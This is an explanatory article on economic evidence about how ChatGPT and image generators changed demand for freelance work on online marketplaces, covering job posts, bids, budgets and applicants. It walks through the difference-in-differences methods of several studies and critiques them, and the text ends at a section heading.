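# How Generative AI Has Changed Demand for Freelancers: Evidence from Online Marketplaces

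## How freelance marketplaces work and how an AI effect is measured

A freelance marketplace, which economists call an online labor market, is a website where clients hire independent workers for remote jobs. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are among the best known. Writers, translators, programmers, designers and lawyers sell their services there, usually one job at a time, to clients ranging from private individuals to Fortune 500 companies. Since 2022, generative AI has been able to do part of this work from written instructions. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, produce text and code, and image models such as Midjourney produce pictures.

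Economists have studied freelance marketplaces for early evidence of how generative AI affects paid work. They wanted to know whether demand for freelancers fell after the tools arrived, and which freelancers were affected. Beginners might have lost work that experienced freelancers kept, or experts might have lost their advantage over beginners who used chatbots. Their findings on this second question conflict, partly because they measure experience in different ways.

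### One job, from post to review

A bakery owner who wants a German version of the bakery's website starts by writing a job post, a public request for work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes this step at a large marketplace that asked to stay anonymous. The client types a title, and the site suggests a list of skill tags, which the client edits. Most posts end up with three to eight tags. The client can also give a budget, an expected duration and the level of experience wanted, from beginners, who charge the least, through intermediate to experienced freelancers, who charge more. Roughly 60% of posts ask for the intermediate level, 30% for the most experienced and 10% for beginners. These details aren't binding, and a beginner can apply for and win a job meant for an experienced freelancer.

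Researchers usually measure demand using job posts. Posts appear early in the hiring process and contain a lot of detail, but they do not show whether the client hired anyone.

Freelancers then browse the posts and send bids (some sites call them proposals), each with the bidder's qualifications and a price. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies bidding at a marketplace with over 70 million registered users. It measures supply by the number of bids and competition by the number of bids per job. The number of registered users is a poor measure of either. About two million freelancers bid at least once between September 2021 and August 2023, but only 132,260 of them bid both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and this 7% sent about 60% of all the bids. Most of the rest bid on a few jobs after signing up and then left.

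If nobody bids on the bakery's job, nobody is hired. Otherwise the owner compares the bids and picks one or none. Each hire creates a contract, so researchers can measure hiring by counting contracts. They can also use contracts to follow one freelancer's workload from month to month. When the translator delivers, the client pays, usually through the marketplace, which therefore has a record of the payment. At the end of 2025, Upwork held $181 million of client money in escrow for freelancers (Upwork, 2026). Upwork calls the total that clients spend through it gross services volume (GSV). Spending can fall because there are fewer contracts or because contracts are cheaper, so a fall is hard to interpret without a count of contracts.

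Finally, the client rates the freelancer, with or without a written review. Ratings matter a lot to the next client, who has little else to go on, but they provide limited data. Of the 132,260 persistent bidders that Liu and colleagues tracked, only 34,325 had a rating, and the average was 4.8 out of 5, which is so high that ratings do little to distinguish the best freelancers from the competent ones.

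The numbers of job posts and contracts can change by different amounts. If the clients who now use ChatGPT instead of posting a job are mostly those who used to post and then hire nobody, posts will fall while contracts hold steady. Two studies of the same months can therefore report different declines and both be correct.

### Why start with such a small market

Freelance marketplaces are useful for studying AI's effect because demand on them can change quickly. A publisher with too many staff writers has to dismiss one or wait for a resignation, which takes time, while a marketplace client can just not post the next job. About half the posts studied by Teutloff and colleagues were for work lasting three weeks or less, so a change in what clients want should show up within weeks. The records also include exact dates and skill tags, which ordinary employment statistics lack.

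Marketplace data let researchers study changes quickly, but they cover only a small share of freelance work. Clients spent $4.03 billion through Upwork in 2025, and the company had 785,000 active clients at the end of that year. For the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported $914 million in client spending and annual spending of about $5,400 per active client, a fraction of one salary. In an earlier report cited by Liu and colleagues, Upwork estimated that American freelancers earned $1.35 trillion in 2022. Upwork's worldwide volume is about 0.3% of that. Liu and colleagues also cite a World Bank estimate that gig work makes up as much as 12% of the global labor market, but that figure is an upper bound and counts people, many of whom earn little from gig work.

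The freelance market is atypical as well as small. Its most common categories are writing and programming, which are also what language models do best, and it doesn't cover in-person work such as roofing or restaurant cooking. Its workers compete across borders, with large numbers in India, Pakistan and the Philippines, and have no notice period to protect their income when work dries up. The effects in regular employment can be quite different. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports economic effects smaller than 1% in Denmark. A drop of a fifth in job posts on a freelance site is therefore an early sign of which freelance services clients no longer need, but not a forecast for regular employment.

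### Which jobs count as exposed

To find an effect of AI, researchers have to separate the jobs AI could affect from those it could not. Teutloff and colleagues sort skills into three groups by who could do the work with a language model.

- **Substitutable:** a non-expert with a language model can do the task about as well as an expert would. The bakery's translation is an example.
- **Complementary:** a non-expert would still do it noticeably worse, but an expert can finish in half the time or less. Web development is the standard case.
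- **Unaffected:** even an expert saves less than half the time. Illustration falls here, because the ChatGPT of November 2022 could not draw.

They first used software to group several million posts into clusters with similar skill tags. Two of them then labeled the clusters independently and kept 55 they felt confident about. They used those 55 to tune instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, until the model matched their labels 93% of the time, then had it label all the clusters. After checking the results by hand and merging some clusters, they had 116: 12 substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected.

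The labels describe what the model could do at its launch, and a skill that was complementary then may not remain complementary. "Unaffected" refers only to the effect of language models. Image models could already generate illustrations in 2022, so a comparison group that includes illustrators may also have been losing work.

The halving of time in these definitions comes from an earlier and more widely used scheme. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked of each whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. The possible answers were:

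- **E0:** no, or only with worse results.
- **E1:** yes, with the model alone, through a chat window such as ChatGPT. Translating a text, writing code to a specification and summarizing a medium-length document all qualify.
- **E2:** not with the model alone, but yes with software that someone could build on top of it, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.
- **E3:** yes, if the worker also has a system that can read and create images. The authors fold this into E2 when they calculate scores.

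An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, and its three versions differ in how they count E2 tasks. Take an invented occupation with ten equally important tasks: three E1, four E2 and three E0. The narrow score, alpha, counts only E1 and is 0.3. The broad score, zeta, counts E1 and E2 equally and is 0.7. Beta, which the authors prefer, gives E2 half weight because somebody still has to build the software, and is 0.5. Across real occupations, the human raters' scores averaged 0.14 for alpha, 0.30 for beta and 0.46 for zeta. Translation and writing, both staples of freelance sites, scored high. Interpreters and translators had the highest alpha of any occupation, with 76.5% of their tasks rated E1, and writers were close to the top on beta.

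The scores look more precise than they are. The authors themselves call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They had GPT-4 label the tasks as well as people, and on E1 the two sets of labels matched 81% of the time. That sounds reassuring until one remembers that each set marked only about 15% of tasks as E1. Two raters who picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets was 0.22, which is weak. (For the broader scores it was much better, around 0.6.)

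A deeper problem is that E1 does not distinguish replacing a worker from helping one. Translation, for example, is rated E1. The bakery's owner may paste the website into ChatGPT and hire nobody, or may hire a translator who now works twice as fast and charges less, and spend the saving on a French version. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not separate these outcomes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues write that there is no accepted interpretation of what a high exposure score means for a worker, and that the scores measure technical feasibility, not whether anyone will adopt the technology. A further problem for studying freelancers is that the underlying government data mostly cover people who are not self-employed.

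The substitutable and complementary labels are meant to fill this gap, but they require more judgment by the researcher. Liu and colleagues instead matched each skill tag to the most similar of 774 occupations, gave it that occupation's score from an index of exposure to language models, and used the middle of the occupations' scores as the cutoff for exposure. By that rule, 917 of their 1,083 groups of jobs, about 85%, count as exposed. Teutloff and colleagues classed only 12 of 116 clusters as substitutable. An "effect on exposed work" is therefore an average over very different sets of jobs in the two studies, and their percentages are not directly comparable.

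### Difference-in-differences

Once the jobs are sorted, nearly all the studies rely on the same comparison. Here it is with invented numbers of weekly job posts:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed work | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other work | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Exposed posts fell by 10, from 100 to 90, while other posts rose by 10 as the market grew. If exposed posts had also risen by 10, there would have been 110, so the actual number was 20 lower. This gap is the difference-in-differences, which is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the other group, or −10 − 10 = −20.

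The loss is 18% of the 110 posts one would have expected, but a freelancer would have seen posts on the site fall by 10%. News reports often confuse these two figures, which can differ widely. In the data of Teutloff and colleagues, posts for substitutable skills fell by 7%, while the estimated effect of ChatGPT was a decline of about 25%, because demand for everything else had gone up.

With many groups of jobs and many weeks, researchers get the same quantity from a regression. In its simplest form it is

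log(posts) = *a* + *b* × Exposed + *c* × After + *d* × (Exposed × After)

where Exposed is 1 for exposed work and 0 otherwise, and After is 1 from the launch onward. The coefficient *b* captures any standing difference between the groups, *c* the growth that all work shared, and *d* the extra change in exposed work, which is the estimate of interest. Many studies replace *b* and *c* with fixed effects, a separate baseline for every group of jobs and for every month, so that a Christmas lull common to the whole site drops out.

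Researchers use logarithms because groups differ in size. A loss of 10 posts is a fifth of a group of 50 but only 0.2% of a group of 5,000. The results are therefore in log points, which are not quite percentages. A coefficient *d* converts to a proportional change of exp(*d*) − 1. In the invented example, *d* is log(0.9) − log(1.1), or −0.20, and exp(−0.20) − 1 gives the same 18% fall as before. Researchers often skip this step. Liu and colleagues read a coefficient of −0.221 as a 22% drop in job posts, but the exact figure is 20%. Teutloff and colleagues report a 25% decline from a coefficient of −0.28, which converts to 24%. Errors of that size are too small to matter, but they grow with the coefficient, and a value of 1.0 means a rise of 172% rather than 100%.

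### Parallel trends and the event-study plot

The calculation above assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Suppose the invented table also covered the year before ChatGPT, when exposed posts fell from 110 to 100 while other posts rose from 90 to 100. If both trends continued, exposed posts would reach 90 and other posts 110 even if AI had no effect. The calculation would still return −20, but the entire difference would come from trends that began before ChatGPT.

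No one can observe the world in which ChatGPT stayed unreleased, so no test can prove the assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the launch, usually with an event-study plot. The horizontal axis counts weeks or months from the launch. Each dot shows how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in a reference period, often the last one before the launch, and a vertical bar through the dot shows the margin of error. If the groups were moving together and the launch reduced demand, the dots should stay near zero before the launch and fall afterward. If they start to slope months before the launch, something else may have caused the change. A gap that keeps widening after the launch suggests that clients took up the tool gradually.

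Both Teutloff and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in trend before ChatGPT's launch. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out some other change in December, such as a new fee on the site or a turn in the economy. ChatGPT also appeared just before the holidays, so a seasonal change could be mistaken for its effect. To check for this, Liu and colleagues reran their analysis with a false launch date exactly a year earlier and found no effect.

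The true date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. It suits this method well because few people expected ChatGPT's success, so clients and freelancers had little chance to adjust in advance. Image models have no single release date. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened its public test version in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. Studies of design work therefore start their "after" period several months earlier than studies of writing do, and an analysis of ChatGPT has to account for the changes image models had already made to the market. Liu and colleagues dropped every combination of skills that included an image-related tag, about 76,000 of 485,000.

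People also started using ChatGPT at different times after its launch. Liu and colleagues had no record of which clients or freelancers used it, so they estimate the average effect of its availability on everyone, including those who never used it.

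## Fewer job posts for writing, coding and image work

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied this method to about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed global marketplace. Over the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, posts for writing, software and engineering fell by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. After image models came out in the summer of 2022, posts for graphic design and 3D modeling fell by 17% relative to the same comparison group.

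The authors counted posts instead of contracts because contracts also depend on supply, such as which freelancers are available and how good they are. The choice makes a large difference on this site because as few as 25% of posts ended in a hire.

### Sorting posts by the skills they share

The marketplace's own categories are broad, so Demirci and colleagues built finer ones from the 2,712 skill tags that clients attach to posts. They treated the tags as points in a network and linked two tags more strongly the more posts included both. Copywriting, for example, often appears with blogging but rarely with circuit design. They then used a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, to find groups of tags with many links within each group and few between groups. The algorithm moves each tag to the group that most improves this separation, merges each group into a single point, and repeats until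 no further improvement is found.

The algorithm found 42 groups. After dropping rare ones and merging three that were all programming, the authors had 15. Each post went to the group that matched most of its tags, so a post with two writing tags and one design tag counts as writing. The main analysis uses eight groups, which the authors sorted into three types:

- **Manual-intensive:** data entry, audio services and video services.
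- **Automation-prone:** writing; software, app and web development; and engineering, which here is mostly electronics and technical computing.
- **Image-generating:** graphic design and 3D modeling.

"Manual-intensive" is an odd label for video editing, which people do at a computer. The paper supports its grouping with an index of how exposed occupations are to language models. Data entry scores 0.17, sound engineering 0.34, video editing 0.66, software development 0.88, electrical engineering 0.90 and writing 1.17. This ranking fits the labels, but video editing scores closer to software development than to data entry. Like the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, the index does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and Teutloff and colleagues label much of the programming work complementary.

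The authors left out translation because Google Translate had already affected it, and cryptocurrency work because that industry was in a slump. They also excluded legal and accounting jobs, some of which require credentials. They dropped social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis because trends in those groups had diverged from the comparison group's before ChatGPT's release. The final sample has 1.2 million fixed-price posts from about 542,000 clients.

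### How far posts fell

The main result for ChatGPT can almost be worked out by hand. These are the average logarithms of weekly posts per country:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, app and web development | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
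| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |

Job posts fell by an average of 0.36 log points in the three automation-prone groups and 0.13 in the three manual-intensive groups, a gap of about 0.24. The regression estimate is −0.234, which converts to the headline figure of 21%.

Posts fell in all six groups, so the total drop in the automation-prone ones was larger than 21%. The market was shrinking, whereas it grew in the data of Teutloff and colleagues. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) found a similar decline on Freelancer.com between January 2022 and April 2024. Their totals work out at about 2,600 posts a day before ChatGPT and 1,900 after it, and posts that did not mention generative AI kept declining after the launch. Some of that drop may have come from the end of the pandemic boom in online hiring.

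Demirci and colleagues also estimated each group separately and repeated everything with three other statistical methods. One is a model designed for counts, which copes better with weeks when a country had no posts. Another allows the effect to differ between groups and over time. The third, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison groups that tracked the exposed work closely before the launch. Converted to percentages, the results are:

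| Change relative to manual-intensive posts | Main estimate | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| All automation-prone work | −21% | −16% to −21% |
| Writing | −30% | −21% to −32% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% | −15% to −17% |
| Engineering | −10% | −8% to −21% |
| All image work | −17% | −10% to −16% |
| Graphic design | −18% | −12% to −17% |
| 3D modeling | −16% | −3% to −16% |

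Writing has the largest fall in the main estimates, and every method shows a substantial fall. The main estimate for engineering is much less certain. It is not statistically significant, and about half of the country-weeks for engineering had no posts, which makes logarithms a poor tool. The count model gives a fall of 21%, twice the main estimate. For 3D modeling, the estimate from one of the four methods is close to zero.

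The margins of error are also less reliable than they look. The authors calculated them by job group, which makes sense because all the posts in a group can rise or fall together, but the method works well only with many groups. The main comparison has six, and the estimate for writing alone compares one group with three. The 21% is also an average that weights engineering, with 2% of posts, the same as software, with about 35%, and small countries the same as large ones. When the authors added up posts across countries first, the fall was 25%.

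For image work, the authors start the "after" period on 20 July 2022, so most of it overlaps with ChatGPT. When they excluded data from after ChatGPT's launch, image posts were still down 13%. This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, and image models are the obvious candidate, although the four months before the launch are a short period to measure.

These results reflect the tools of 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT could then draft an article or a piece of code, but it could not build and test a whole website by itself. The 21% figure for software is therefore no guide to how later coding tools affected demand for programmers. The decline in writing posts continued. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a study of Upwork posts, reports a sharp drop in content-writing posts between 2023 and 2025.

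### Searches for ChatGPT

If technology companies had cut their freelance budgets in December 2022, posts for software and engineering would have fallen relative to data entry, and the calculation above would have included that drop in its estimate of ChatGPT's effect. To make such explanations less likely, Demirci and colleagues looked for a measure of how strongly people associated ChatGPT with each kind of work.

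They used Google's index of search volume for phrases such as "ChatGPT writing" and "ChatGPT data entry". The index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest volume in the comparison. After the launch, it rose most for writing, then engineering, then software, and stayed close to zero for data entry, audio and video. They reran the regression with this weekly index in place of the yes-or-no label for exposed work. A one-standard-deviation increase, about 20 points, was associated with 8% fewer posts.

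The search data show that posts fell most in the kinds of work where people were most interested in using ChatGPT, whereas a before-and-after comparison shows only that posts fell after a certain date. A general cut in technology budgets would not explain why writing had both the most searches and the largest fall, since writing is not especially a technology service.

The link is still fairly loose. Google does not reveal who was searching, and many of the people who typed "ChatGPT writing" were probably students or writers, not clients. There are also only six groups. Three of them had hardly any searches, so much of the correlation repeats the original comparison between automation-prone and manual-intensive work. The new information is in the order of the other three, and there the match is imperfect. Engineering attracted more searches than software, but in the main estimates its posts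 fell only half as much. (The count model reverses that order and fits the searches better.)

### Better-paid posts, or fewer cheap ones

The posts that remained were slightly different from those before. To study them, the authors looked only at clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's launch, about 35% of the sample, and compared each client's later posts with the same client's earlier ones. Relative to manual-intensive work, automation-prone posts changed in three ways:

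- The maximum budget rose by 5.7%, or about $13 on an average of $222.
- The number of bids per post rose by 8.6%.
- The number of skill tags, which the authors use as a measure of complexity, rose by 2.2%.

If the same share of posts still ended in a hire, the increase in bids cut each bid's chance of winning by about 8%. The increase in complexity is tiny, about one extra tag for every ten posts, and a tag count is a crude measure of difficulty. New work with ChatGPT did little to make up for the lost posts. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, a news report on the study, the researchers found only 903 posts asking for ChatGPT skills.

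The increase in budgets, which the article's abstract describes as the remaining jobs offering higher pay, does not necessarily mean that any client is paying more, because an average also rises when low-paid jobs disappear. In an invented example, ten writing posts include six for blog articles at $50 and four for product manuals at $300, so the average budget is $150. If ChatGPT takes over three of the blog articles, the average of the seven remaining posts is $193, a rise of 29%. The manuals still pay $300 and the remaining articles still pay $50, but the total on offer has dropped from $1,500 to $1,350. Economists call this a composition effect, because the average changes with the mix of jobs and not with the price of any one job.

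If 21% of posts disappeared and the average budget was $222, the lost posts would only need to have averaged about $174 for the rest to average 5.7% more, which is the actual increase. Comparing each client with itself removes the effect of low-budget clients leaving the site, but it does not solve the problem, because a client who used to order both articles and manuals may now order only manuals.

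The researchers lean toward this explanation. Xinrong Zhu (2024), in *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?*, describes the team's "hunch" that AI was replacing the simpler, shorter jobs while clients still needed people for complex ones. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* draws on the company's own records and similarly identifies the "lowest-value, most transactional jobs" as the ones AI is replacing. Upwork has an interest in describing the losses as minor, but the claim fits the budget figures. Testing it properly would require prices for the same kind of job before and after ChatGPT, or individual freelancers' rates over time, because budgets record what clients are prepared to pay and not what freelancers receive.

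### Whether manual-intensive work is a fair comparison

The 21% estimate depends heavily on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, posts for automation-prone work would have followed the same trend as posts for data entry, audio and video work. This is doubtful for data entry, because its common tags include web scraping, Excel and Visual Basic, which ChatGPT could help with in 2023. Data entry posts also fell by 0.24 log points, exactly as much as engineering posts. If data entry were the only comparison group, the estimated average fall in automation-prone work would be about 12%, and engineering would show no effect. The average fall would be about 25% if the comparison group included only audio and video.

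The better estimate depends on why data entry posts fell. If ChatGPT was replacing data entry too, the comparison group also lost work to AI, and 21% is too low. If clients cut back on routine office work for some other reason, and cut engineering and software work for the same reason, 21% is too high. The post counts alone don't show which explanation is right.

Demirci and colleagues checked this with several other comparisons. When they added legal, accounting, marketing, search engine optimization and statistics posts to the comparison group, the estimate barely changed, at 22%. Those five groups alone showed no significant change relative to manual-intensive work, which suggests that data entry, audio and video were not unusual. However, they had originally excluded three of the five groups because of earlier trends in those posts, which weakens this check.

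The researchers also used local jobs as a comparison group, since a chatbot is unlikely to replace work that requires someone to be physically present. Relative to local jobs, automation-prone posts fell by 31%. This suggests that the main estimate is too low, but local jobs make up only 1% of posts, and demand for them may have risen for unrelated reasons. Among hourly jobs, which the main sample excludes, the fall was smaller, about 14%, and only weakly significant.

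Before ChatGPT launched, the gap between automation-prone and manual-intensive posts stayed close to its starting level in the event-study plot, and a formal test found no significant difference in trend. Like Liu and colleagues, the authors tried a false launch date a year early, in November 2021, and found a fall of about 7%, which was not statistically significant. With so few groups, though, the test could easily miss a real downward trend of that size, and in that case part of the 21% fall would have happened without ChatGPT.

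## Job posts by skill and by the experience clients ask for

Demirci and colleagues put all software work, about a third of the posts in their sample, into a single group, so they cannot tell whether clients stopped posting small website repairs or large machine learning projects, or whether they still wanted experts. Teutloff and colleagues divided more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into much finer groups, and their data include the experience level each client asked for. After ChatGPT's launch, posts for substitutable skills fell by about 24% relative to unaffected skills, while complementary skills showed no clear change on average.

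They also report that demand for novices declined in complementary skills, a finding that later papers and news releases have repeated. Posts for novices in those skills actually rose after the launch, about as much as posts for veterans did. They declined only relative to novice posts in unaffected skills, which rose much more.

### From skill tags to 116 clusters

The marketplace sometimes renames its skill tags, which makes counts of posts by tag less reliable. For example, "news writing style" was a tag in 2021 and 2022, and "news writing" was a tag in 2022 and 2023. A method that links tags when they appear in the same posts, as Demirci and colleagues' does, may treat these as two skills, one of which disappeared as the other grew.

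Teutloff and colleagues therefore grouped posts by the meaning of their tags. They turned each post's tags into a short text beginning "Expert in" and used a small language model to convert each text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then compressed the lists and ran an algorithm that groups posts where many similar ones sit close together, which produced 286 clusters.

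GPT-4o first labeled 31 of the 286 clusters substitutable, meaning ChatGPT could stand in for an expert, 164 complementary, meaning it could speed one up, and 91 unaffected, meaning it could do neither. The researchers read its reasons and changed the labels they disagreed with. They also merged small clusters whose counts jumped when the site renamed a tag. That left 116 clusters, only 12 of them substitutable.

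GPT-4o's 93% agreement with the researchers probably overstates how reliable its labels are, because the researchers measured it on the same 55 clusters they had used to tune its instructions. Agreement was probably lower on the harder clusters. Errors would matter most in the substitutable group, which has only 12 clusters, so each one has a large influence on the average.

### The regression and its main result

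The regression extends the simple one for exposed and other work to three groups:

log(posts) = *β₀* + *β₁* × Complementary + *β₂* × Substitutable + *γ* × After + *δ₁* × (Complementary × After) + *δ₂* × (Substitutable × After) + *ε*

There are 11,960 observations, each covering one cluster in one week. Unaffected clusters have 0 for both Complementary and Substitutable. The last term, *ε*, is the variation that the other terms don't explain, such as the effect of an unusually busy week.

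| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *β₀* | Average log of weekly posts in unaffected clusters before the launch | 5.21 |
| *β₁* | How complementary clusters differed from that before the launch | −0.10 |
| *β₂* | How substitutable clusters differed from that before the launch | 0.05 |
| *γ* | Change in unaffected clusters after the launch | 0.16 |
| *δ₁* | Extra change in complementary clusters | −0.05 |
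| *δ₂* | Extra change in substitutable clusters | −0.28 |

The terms that apply to each kind of cluster add up to the log of its typical weekly posts. For a substitutable cluster after the launch, the sum is 5.21 + 0.05 + 0.16 − 0.28 = 5.14, which gives exp(5.14), or about 171 posts a week.

| Typical cluster | Posts per week before | Posts per week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 183 | 215 | +17% |
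| Complementary | 166 | 185 | +12% |
| Substitutable | 192 | 171 | −11% |

Teutloff and colleagues give the last figure as −7%, which they got by combining the 24% relative fall and the 17% general rise. But these are percentages of different amounts. If the typical substitutable cluster had grown as fast as unaffected work, it would have gone from 192 posts to 226. Taking 24% off 226 leaves 171, which is 11% below 192. Adding the log points first (0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12) and converting the sum to a percentage gives the same answer.

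The margins of error are wide. For substitutable skills, the relative fall could be anywhere from 10% to 37%. For complementary skills, the estimate is a relative fall of 5%, but the range runs from a 14% fall to a 5% rise, so a moderate loss is possible even though the change is not statistically significant. The 11% drop in substitutable posts is also uncertain, because the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.08 for the change of −0.12, which is too large to rule out no change. The firmer finding is that substitutable work did not grow while the rest of the site did.

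The relative fall stayed at 0.28 or 0.29 log points after adding separate baselines for each week and cluster, or controls for job length and experience level. A check using a false launch date of 30 May 2022 found no effect. Image models might have reduced demand in the comparison group, but dropping the clusters from that group in which graphic design was an important skill barely changed the results.

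Because only 12 clusters are substitutable, they also checked whether chance could produce such a gap. They repeatedly shuffled the three labels among the clusters at random and reran the regression. Compared with the shuffled results, the estimate from the true labels was about as unusual as the ordinary standard errors implied.

### Short jobs, and the skills at the extremes

Separate regressions for each expected job length show that the loss of substitutable work was concentrated in the shortest jobs. In the table, the middle column compares substitutable posts with unaffected posts of the same length, and the last column adds back the general growth.

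| Expected length | Change relative to unaffected posts | Change in the posts themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% | −16% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% | 0% |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% | +7% |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% | 0% |

Only the relative fall for the shortest jobs is statistically significant. Teutloff and colleagues describe the pattern as a shift from short gigs to longer projects. But the number of longer posts hardly changed, so clients seem to have posted fewer small jobs rather than combined them into bigger ones. This would fit Demirci and colleagues' suspicion that ChatGPT took over simpler and shorter work first.

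In separate estimates for each of the 71 substitutable and complementary clusters, job posts for writing websites' "about us" pages fell the most, by 59% relative to unaffected work, followed by writing about real estate at 52%. Posts for blog writing, the largest of the 71, fell by 20%, and those for translation between Western European languages by 23%. Posts for translation of less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew fell less, and ChatGPT was also weaker in those languages. Posts for fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos did not fall significantly.

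Posts for AI-powered chatbots rose by 179%. Posts for machine learning also rose, by 24% according to the paper's abstract but 29% according to its results. Confusing log points with percentages would not explain the difference, since 0.24 log points is 27%. *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, a University of Copenhagen news release about the study, lists other complementary skills among the losers, including business analysis, data science and statistics, and web design with JavaScript.

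The authors warn that individual clusters may have had their own trends before ChatGPT, and advise readers to focus on the top and bottom of the ranking. But among 71 noisy estimates, the most extreme are likely to be there partly by luck, so the true fall for "about us" pages is probably smaller than 59%. The direction of the change is much more believable than its size, because the clusters at the bottom are so similar to one another.

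The growth in chatbot posts is also weaker evidence about complementary skills than it seems. Chatbot development is labeled complementary because ChatGPT can speed up a chatbot developer's work, but the posts multiplied mostly because clients wanted a new product that ChatGPT had just made popular. A web developer who now works twice as fast is selling something clients already wanted before ChatGPT. The growth in chatbot posts doesn't show whether clients order more expert work when it becomes cheaper or faster.

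### Two labels for programming

Programming is mostly complementary to generative AI in this study, whereas Demirci and colleagues call it prone to automation. The two teams asked different questions about this work.

Demirci and colleagues describe writing, engineering and software as work that is susceptible to "digitalization or automation", and support this with their exposure index. The index is based on a survey that asked people how far language models could help with 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Each occupation's score depends on the abilities it requires. The index covers both substitution and augmentation, so software would score just as high if language models only made programmers faster.

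Teutloff and colleagues ask who could do the job with ChatGPT. In November 2022, a bakery owner could get ChatGPT to write some code but would probably have struggled to turn it into a working online shop. An experienced developer could use the same code to finish sooner. By that test, programming is complementary, and the exposure index is not enough to justify the label "automation-prone".

Even with a better label, the number of posts in a cluster doesn't fully show how demand changed. Jobs in the same cluster vary widely in difficulty. If the bakery's owner can now fix a broken contact form without help, one post disappears, even though building the whole site still takes an expert. A developer who works faster can also be paid for fewer hours while the number of posts stays the same.

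The teams' estimates also differ, and relabeling the work does not explain the difference. Demirci and colleagues found that software posts fell by 21% relative to data entry, audio and video work. Posts for complementary skills fell by an estimated 5% relative to unaffected skills, though the true change could be zero. The gap may come partly from the different comparison groups and partly from how the studies average their results. Complementary skills include much besides programming, and each of the 59 clusters counts equally, so a small specialty has as much weight as a large web development cluster. Demirci and colleagues count all software posts together, which gives the most common kinds of work the most weight.

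Among the programming clusters, those built around the website languages JavaScript, HTML and CSS lost the most. A fall in ordinary web work alongside growth in some specialties could produce both results. Liu and colleagues' evidence is closer to that of Demirci and colleagues. Relative to less exposed work, posts fell by about 18% in their programming-heavy groups and 21% in other exposed work, and the difference was not significant. Yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also cite evidence that web developers completed more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT's launch. "Complementary" describes programming in 2022 and 2023 more accurately, but clients would not necessarily keep posting programming jobs even if AI complemented the work.

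### Budgets and applicants

Teutloff and colleagues argue that posts fell because clients wanted less work done by freelancers, not because the supply of freelancers changed. Clients might also have posted less if good translators had left the site or raised their prices. But the researchers point out that clients write the posts, so posts are a fairly direct measure of what clients want, and they support their argument with data on budgets and applicants.

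A shortage of freelancers should have pushed prices up. Among posts that state a budget, the average budget for substitutable skills did not rise relative to unaffected skills. The paper's claim that it did not change is too strong, because the estimate is a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 23% fall to a 1% rise. But a fall in budgets would also suggest weaker demand, so the argument against a shortage still holds. The estimated fall is hard to reconcile with the 5.7% rise in budgets that Demirci and colleagues found by comparing each client's posts with the same client's earlier ones.

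The argument about applicants relies on a simple identity:

log(applicants per post) = log(total applicants) − log(posts)

Relative to unaffected skills, applicants per post for substitutable skills rose by 0.20 log points, or 22%, while posts fell by 0.28 log points. This implies that total applicants fell by 0.08 log points (0.20 − 0.28), which is within the margin of error. The authors conclude that the same number of applicants were competing for fewer jobs.

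This result is also relative to unaffected skills. Without that comparison, applicants per post in substitutable work rose by 0.26 log points, from about 20 to 27 in a typical cluster. Posts fell by 0.12 log points and total applicants rose by 0.14, or 15%. (Someone who applies for five jobs counts as five applicants.) About half of the extra competition therefore came from more applications and half from fewer posts. Applications grew even faster in unaffected work, so ChatGPT is not an obvious cause of their increase, but translators on the site still faced both more applications and fewer posts. Applicants per post also rose in complementary skills, by 14%.

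Liu and colleagues found a larger change on the supply side. Bids for exposed work fell by 15% relative to less exposed work, somewhat less than posts did. Posts dropped as soon as ChatGPT arrived and kept falling, whereas bids declined only gradually. This timing is good evidence that clients cut back first and freelancers responded.

Teutloff and colleagues lack two kinds of data needed to attribute the drop in job posts to a fall in demand alone. They don't know what freelancers were paid, and falling prices could have softened the drop. They also don't know who the applicants were, and clients might have posted less because applicants had become less capable. Teutloff and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because clients on the site can withhold payment for poor work.

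### Posts for novices and veterans

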